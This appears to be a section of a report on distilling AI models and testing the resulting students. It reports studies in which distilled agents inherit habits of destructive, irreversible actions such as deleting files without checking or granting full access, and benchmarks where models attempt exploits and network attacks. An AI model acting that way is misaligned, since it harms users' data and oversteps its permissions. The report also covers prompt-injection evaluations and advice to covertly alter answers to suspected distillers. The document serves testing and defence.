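- **Prompt injection.** None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded in redirecting it. It also held out longer than other open models against attacks designed specifically for it, though not as long as the closed US models.

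GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious, which is consistent with earlier findings that a model may refuse in conversation and still act when it has tools.

In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the US models as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had set up. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any protection that Z.ai's service might add. This comparison is a fair way to estimate what a user could do with each model, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 itself, apart from such protections, has learned to refuse less than Claude.

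In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards but kept their trained refusals. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, GPT-5.5 reached 40.7% of the possible milestones, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1%, and GLM-5.2 reached 21.4%. The US models' trained refusals evidently did not stop them from doing much of this work. GLM-5.2 may therefore resemble its alleged teachers in developing exploits when asked, but it lacks the classifier that screens the public's use of them.

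The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found much the same with Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. K3 was also considerably less skilled than the best US models. It gained full control of its target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

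The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this gap. Claude's classifiers block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of these skills. K3 could then match leading models in ordinary programming without learning to build exploits. If so, the teacher's classifiers limited what the student could do, even though the student has none.

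This is plausible but hard to confirm. K3 may simply be less capable, and its overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark. Anthropic's finding that dangerous skills can emerge from exchanges about other subjects suggests that blocking answers protects only partly. Still, companies appear to notice differences in safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its stronger safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

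None of these results shows that distillation caused a weakness. Only the developer could test that, by comparing the model with the same model trained without the US data. A weakness may also arise because a company does little safety training of its own, or because training on harmless agent tasks weakens existing refusals. Good results are also hard to attribute, since GLM-5.2's refusals could come from Claude's answers or from Z.ai's own work. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to prompt injection than leading US models, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. DeepSeek and Z.ai both allegedly distilled Claude, so the rest of their training probably explains much of the difference.

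CAISI avoided another source of error by running the weights itself. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. A safety test that went through their services could have measured Claude's behaviour instead. But even accurate results for downloadable models apply only to the original weights. Users can edit the weights of any such model, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and GLM-5.2, to remove refusals.

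### How much distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' accusations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral technique. The agencies and Anthropic also call distillation legitimate in itself, but they object to its use without permission and on an industrial scale.

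Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. In a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official called it the main reason these models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of their effect. Using a teacher's answers to improve a student is a research problem, and some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse. Raoof and colleagues' experiments support this, since the strongest of their five teachers produced the weakest student. However, Anthropic reports that its own experiments achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

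Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict AI models further. The effect on safety depends on whether a company without access to distillation would have released a less capable model or a better protected one. If the company's own safety training is weak, preventing distillation might delay a dangerous skill without making the eventual model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

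The accusers also have their own interests. Fudan University points out that Anthropic's February announcement defended US controls on chip exports to China, and describes the exchange of information between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as an effort to curb Chinese competitors. Anthropic does argue in the announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, and every successful student is a cheaper rival to Claude. These motives don't make the accusations false, but they are a good reason to rely on outside tests for claims about safety. CAISI, however, belongs to a government that has taken a side in the dispute.

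### Deliberately altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise US companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the data less valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, calls this the most striking recommendation because companies would make the changes without telling the user.

The effect on a student depends on how the provider changes the teacher's outputs. Shortening explanations or leaving out useful steps would mainly make the student less capable. If the provider introduced errors into code or tool calls, a student trained on them might later make the same errors when working for people who had nothing to do with the distillation.

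Filtering would remove the obvious errors but leave the subtle ones. Suppose a company collects 10,000 runs from the file-management teacher, and the provider has altered 1,000 of them. In 800, the change makes the task fail. In the other 200, the agent skips `stat_file` and archives or deletes the file without checking for a backup. If all the unaltered runs succeed, an outcome check keeps 9,200 runs, including those 200. They make up about 2% of the remaining data, but they all teach the student to skip a safety check, and the student's test scores would not show this.

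The agencies note that the accused companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. These checks would encourage providers to make their changes harder to notice, which would also make them harder for a safety tester to find in the finished student. The damage might also extend beyond the altered tasks. Gulati and Raval's vision-language model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow set of racist examples, although that data was far more extreme than a few skipped checks. Nobody would know the effect of a particular alteration without training a student on it.

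Some altered answers would also reach people using them for real work. If Anthropic is right that companies forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, those customers would have received any altered answers. A provider would also alter answers for some users it wrongly suspected of distilling. Suppose 1% of a million requests come from distillers, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 0.5% of all other requests. It would flag 9,000 requests from distillers and 4,950 from everyone else, so about 35% of the altered answers would go to people who weren't distilling. A provider could reduce this share by acting only when it is very confident, but it would then miss more distillers.

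Measures against distillation are especially likely to affect safety researchers, because a benchmark run can have all the signs of distillation that Anthropic lists, which are large volumes, repetitive prompts and a focus on a few skills. If a provider secretly altered its answers to an outside tester, the published results would describe a model that ordinary users never get, and the teacher's oversight history would become less reliable. Openly blocking a request avoids this problem, because the tester knows an answer is missing and can ask for access.

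## Testing a distilled agent and limiting what it can do

A student has different weights from its teacher and may behave differently, so its developer can't rely on the teacher's test results. The developer has to test the student itself, in conditions close to those it will work in, and limit the damage it could do if the tests missed a problem.

### Ambiguous, forbidden and required actions

A test made of harmful requests shows whether an agent refuses them. It doesn't show what the agent does when a harmless task leaves room for a destructive choice. For their deletion experiment, Dang and colleagues therefore wrote three sets of tasks:

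| Set | Tasks | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 100 | An account has unusual login activity. | A mild action, such as flagging the account |
| Forbidden | 20 | An account is under a legal hold. | No deletion |
| Required | 20 | An account belongs to a confirmed botnet, and policy demands its removal. | Deletion |

Without tasks that require deletion, an agent that never deleted anything would get a perfect score. One group of students learned from teachers trained to prefer reversible actions. When deletion was required, these students chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model.

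The number of harmless options also affects the result. Dang and colleagues varied how many the agent could choose from and measured how often its first action on the ambiguous tasks was destructive:

| Harmless options | Original model | Student of the deleting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% |
| Full menu | 1.2% | 35.5% |

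With only one harmless option, both models usually chose the destructive one, so the test barely distinguished them. The gap between them was widest with five harmless options. A developer should test the student with the same tools it will have in deployment, because a rate of destructive choices measured with more options could be far too low.

Tests should also run the tools, because even the harmless control students looked destructive when they wrote plans that nobody executed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, likewise asks developers to test a model with tools and surrounding software that match what it will probably have in use.

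Developers should also publish the exact test conditions. Hahm and colleagues report that their Llama web agent carried out 61.9% of the harmful tasks in one experiment and 76.2% in another, apparently after the same training.

### What to compare the student with

A student's destructive rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the same model before training. When tools ran, 40.9% of the runs by Dang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter students ended in destruction, compared with 25.0% for the original 3-billion-parameter model, so training added 15.9 percentage points. Comparing the students with the original 8-billion-parameter model, whose rate was 6.4%, would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

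Comparing the distilled student with the untrained student shows how much the training changed in total. A student distilled from a neutral teacher shows how much of that change would have happened with any teacher. A company that suspects its teacher has an accidental habit has no neutral copy of that teacher, but it can have a different model attempt the same tasks in the same format and train a second student on those runs. If both students become more destructive, the format or the choice of tasks is a more likely cause than the first teacher's habits.

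Developers should also run the same tests on the teacher, where a habit is often stronger and easier to find. In Dang and colleagues' tests with shell commands, the 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers tried `chmod` first in 95% to 100% of tasks, and their students in 30% to 55%. On TerminalBench, the teacher's first permission command gave every user full access in 43 of 84 tasks, compared with 2 of 26 for its student. At those rates, ten tasks would almost certainly reveal the teacher's habit but would miss the student's 45% of the time. Outsiders can test a closed teacher this way too, because the tests only require sending it tasks.

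### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent does something destructive with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no destructive act is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that a clean test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when *n* is large. The table applies the formula to an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day:

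| Trials with no destructive act | Highest rate still plausible | Destructive acts per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. A single destructive act in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. A perfect score on 20 forbidden tasks is weak evidence, since an agent that breaks the rule one time in eight could get that score by luck.

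These figures assume independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Dang and colleagues gave each student 100 ambiguous tasks five times, for 500 trials. If an agent always did the same thing on the same task, those 500 trials would provide only as much information as 100. If the behavior never appeared, its true rate could then still be as high as 3%, rather than 0.6%. New tasks are therefore more informative than repeats. An earlier version of the study used only 20 tasks and found larger effects. Transfer between large and small models also appeared stronger in one direction, but that difference disappeared with 100 tasks.

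Comparing two models takes many trials if the difference between them is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 25%, a tester needs about 50 independent trials per model. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes about 430 per model.

Even a very large test covers only one set of weights. In the plan-only test, one of Dang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter students made no destructive first choices in 500 trials. Two others, trained by the same recipe with different seeds, made destructive first choices in 21.8% and 28.0% of trials. A developer who had trained only the first would have found nothing wrong with the recipe. Tiny changes to the data can matter too. When the researchers removed one plan from an 8-billion-parameter student's training data and retrained it, its rate of destructive first choices rose from 8.8% to 27.8%.

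The same formula applies to training recipes. If three students trained with different seeds all pass, as many as 63% of the recipe's future students could still fail. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 students, all passing. Testing each model before release, and again after any further training or compression, is usually cheaper.

### Safety benchmarks in current use

Developers can use published benchmarks instead of writing every test task themselves, but each benchmark covers only some dangers. Among those used on small models, AgentHarm and WebTailBench-Refusals test openly harmful requests, AgentDojo tests instructions hidden in tool replies, and SEAM tests harm that depends on an earlier screen. Fara-7B refused 94.2% of requests in the chat version of AgentHarm, but this result doesn't show whether the model also refuses when it has tools.

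A student with the deletion habit could still do well on the first three, because it could refuse every harmful request and ignore every injected instruction but delete a file during an ordinary clean-up. OS-Harm comes closer to testing for this habit, because it covers mistakes made by agents operating a desktop computer, as well as deliberate misuse and prompt injection. But many small agents still fail a large share of ordinary desktop tasks, which can make them look safer than they are.

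A developer should therefore report three rates for each model: harmful tasks carried out, harmful tasks refused, and similar harmless tasks completed. The developer should also run the same benchmarks on the student model from before distillation, since the distilled model's scores alone don't show what distillation changed.

### Limits outside the model

Bringing the plausible rate down to one destructive act a day would take 30,000 clean trials for every new version of a student. Changing what the agent can do is often easier.

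The most reliable limit is a narrow permission. If the file-management agent's account has no right to delete files, the agent can't delete any, whatever it learned from its teacher. Removing `delete_file` from its list of tools is not enough if the agent can also run shell commands, so the operating system or the storage service has to enforce the rule. The user of a screen agent can't remove buttons from other people's websites, but can give the agent a separate account with fewer rights or a payment card with a low limit.

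Developers could also make actions reversible. For example, the harness could carry out `delete_file` by moving the file to a trash folder for 30 days, so that people could restore a wrongly deleted file if they noticed in time. The results for different menus also suggest offering several harmless tools. With more options, the deleting teacher's student chose destruction less often, although its rate levelled off at about 36%.

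Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, can't be undone, so the software should ask a person first. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and proposes 300 deletions, 100 of them mistakes. If reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, ten get through. If the software instead asked before every action, at 20 actions per task, reviewers would get 200,000 requests a day and would soon approve them without reading.

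The harness, rather than the model, should trigger these requests. Fara-7B learned to stop at critical points, but that protection fails whenever it doesn't recognise one. The request should also show facts taken directly from the system, such as when someone last opened the file and whether a backup exists, because a small agent's own summary may contradict what was on the screen.

Logs help people find a mistake after it happens and stop it from recurring. A useful log contains every action and observation, the model's exact version and, for a screen agent, the screenshots. Software can raise an alarm if, for example, deletions rise to three times their usual number. Dang and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring alongside behavioural tests. The developer can also turn each logged incident into a test for the student's next version, which gives the student its own oversight history.

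### When the model runs on the user's own device

Someone who downloads a student's weights can run them with any software. This changes who controls each limit:

| Limit | Agent on the developer's servers | Agent on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Developer and user | User, or an employer who manages the device |
| Undoing actions | Possible | Possible if the device keeps old versions |
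| Confirmation | Developer can enforce it | User can switch it off |
| Logs | Developer can search for patterns across users | Logs stay on the device unless the user shares them |
| Withdrawing a faulty model | Possible | Developer can only offer a replacement |
| Checks by a bank or website | Still work | Still work |

Most protections against the agent's own mistakes still work for a careful user. The developer can supply a harness with safe settings on by default, and the user has good reason to keep them. These protections do little against a user who wants to cause harm, because that user can remove the harness and train away the agent's refusals. The only limits that still apply are those that someone else controls, such as a bank's confirmation step.

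The missing logs also slow down repairs. If a student deletes the wrong file on 1,000 laptops, each owner sees one mistake, and the developer may never learn of the pattern.

### Records of origin

Dang and colleagues argue that a distilled agent's origin should be part of its safety case. A useful record would include the teacher's name and version, the instructions it received, the source of the tasks, the student's starting model and the training seed. The instructions matter because a student can learn from the reasoning of a teacher that was told to cheat, even if the training data omits those instructions.

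The record should also show what the filters removed. In the deletion experiment, the teachers wrote plans for 60 prompts. After filtering, the three deleting teachers' plans covered 22, 52 and 38 prompts, while the control teachers' plans covered all 60. Someone reading the surviving plans would see nothing wrong, but with a list of the removed plans they would see that the filter had discarded most of what one teacher wrote, which is a good reason to test that teacher.

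Records help only if they are accurate and go back far enough. If a developer conceals the teacher, investigators have to look for traces in text. Dang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, and it perfectly separated the deleting teachers' plans from the original model's. The classifier was less accurate at distinguishing the deleting teachers from the format-matched ones, ranking a random pair of plans correctly 85% to 88% of the time from phrasing and 73% to 78% from the order of tool calls.

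Those tests compared text from known models on the same prompts. Identifying the teacher of a finished student is harder, because the student's style also reflects its other training data and an unknown number of models could have contributed. Two models may resemble each other because both learned from a third. If a student answers with another model's name when asked what it is, that is also weak evidence, because public web pages contain many such answers.

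To help identify students trained on its model's output, a provider could watermark the teacher's text by making certain word choices slightly more frequent, then check whether a suspected student favours the same choices. Paraphrasing the text before training would weaken that signal. Even a tester who was certain of the teacher would know only which habits to look for, not whether the student has them.

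### Which students the EU's rules cover

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is risk specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, but developers can contest this. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

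The legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a distilled model's compute total includes the compute used to train the original model. If the same count applies to the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, a 4-billion-parameter student of a leading model could fall under the strictest rules.

Outsiders who train an existing open model will rarely be covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens, so if the original model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 10 trillion. A set of 100,000 agent runs of 20,000 tokens each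 contains 2 billion tokens, 5,000 times fewer than that limit. It is unclear whether the teacher's compute would also count.

### Whether a student can count as similarly safe

A provider that follows the Code of Practice can do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets out the conditions. The comparison model, called a safe reference model, must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well enough to assess it fully, which includes having its weights, and must have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

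The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. Its scores on short capability tests are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or safety measures that would foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

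Another published copy of the European Commission's text adds architecture and affordances, such as access to tools, to the third condition. Under that wording, a provider would also have to consider what changes when a student model distilled from a chat model becomes an agent.

A company's own student model could qualify, since the company has the teacher's weights and assessment, and a smaller student usually scores lower on capability tests. The third condition is harder to meet because distillation can weaken refusals and the student may lack the classifiers that protect the teacher. Even a developer who hasn't tested for such differences has reason to suspect them, given the published evidence of lost refusals. The Code also requires a wide safety margin where information is missing, and a written justification to the AI Office. To make a convincing case, the developer would need to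 test the student's refusals and its behaviour on ambiguous tasks.

A company that distilled another developer's closed model can't use that teacher as the reference, because it doesn't have the weights. It could compare the student with one of its own earlier models instead. An open teacher might serve as the reference if the company also has the other information a full assessment requires.

The developer of a model with this status doesn't have to have it tested by independent evaluators or give outside researchers access to it. These outsiders are among the most likely to discover a habit that the student's developer hasn't thought to test for. The developer is also excused from publishing a summary of the model's safety report and, if the model qualifies for every identified risk, from updating that report every six months.

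The Code ties some of the student's oversight to what happens to its teacher. A serious incident involving a similar model, which can include the reference model, is grounds for updating the student's report. If the teacher loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another safe reference or fully assess the student. Each comparison covers only one version of a model, so a student retrained with another seed would presumably need its own comparison.

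All of this concerns very large harms. The Code names four risks that every provider must examine: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. An agent that deletes the wrong file in 1% of its tasks would normally fall outside these categories, so its developer could meet every condition without testing for such errors.
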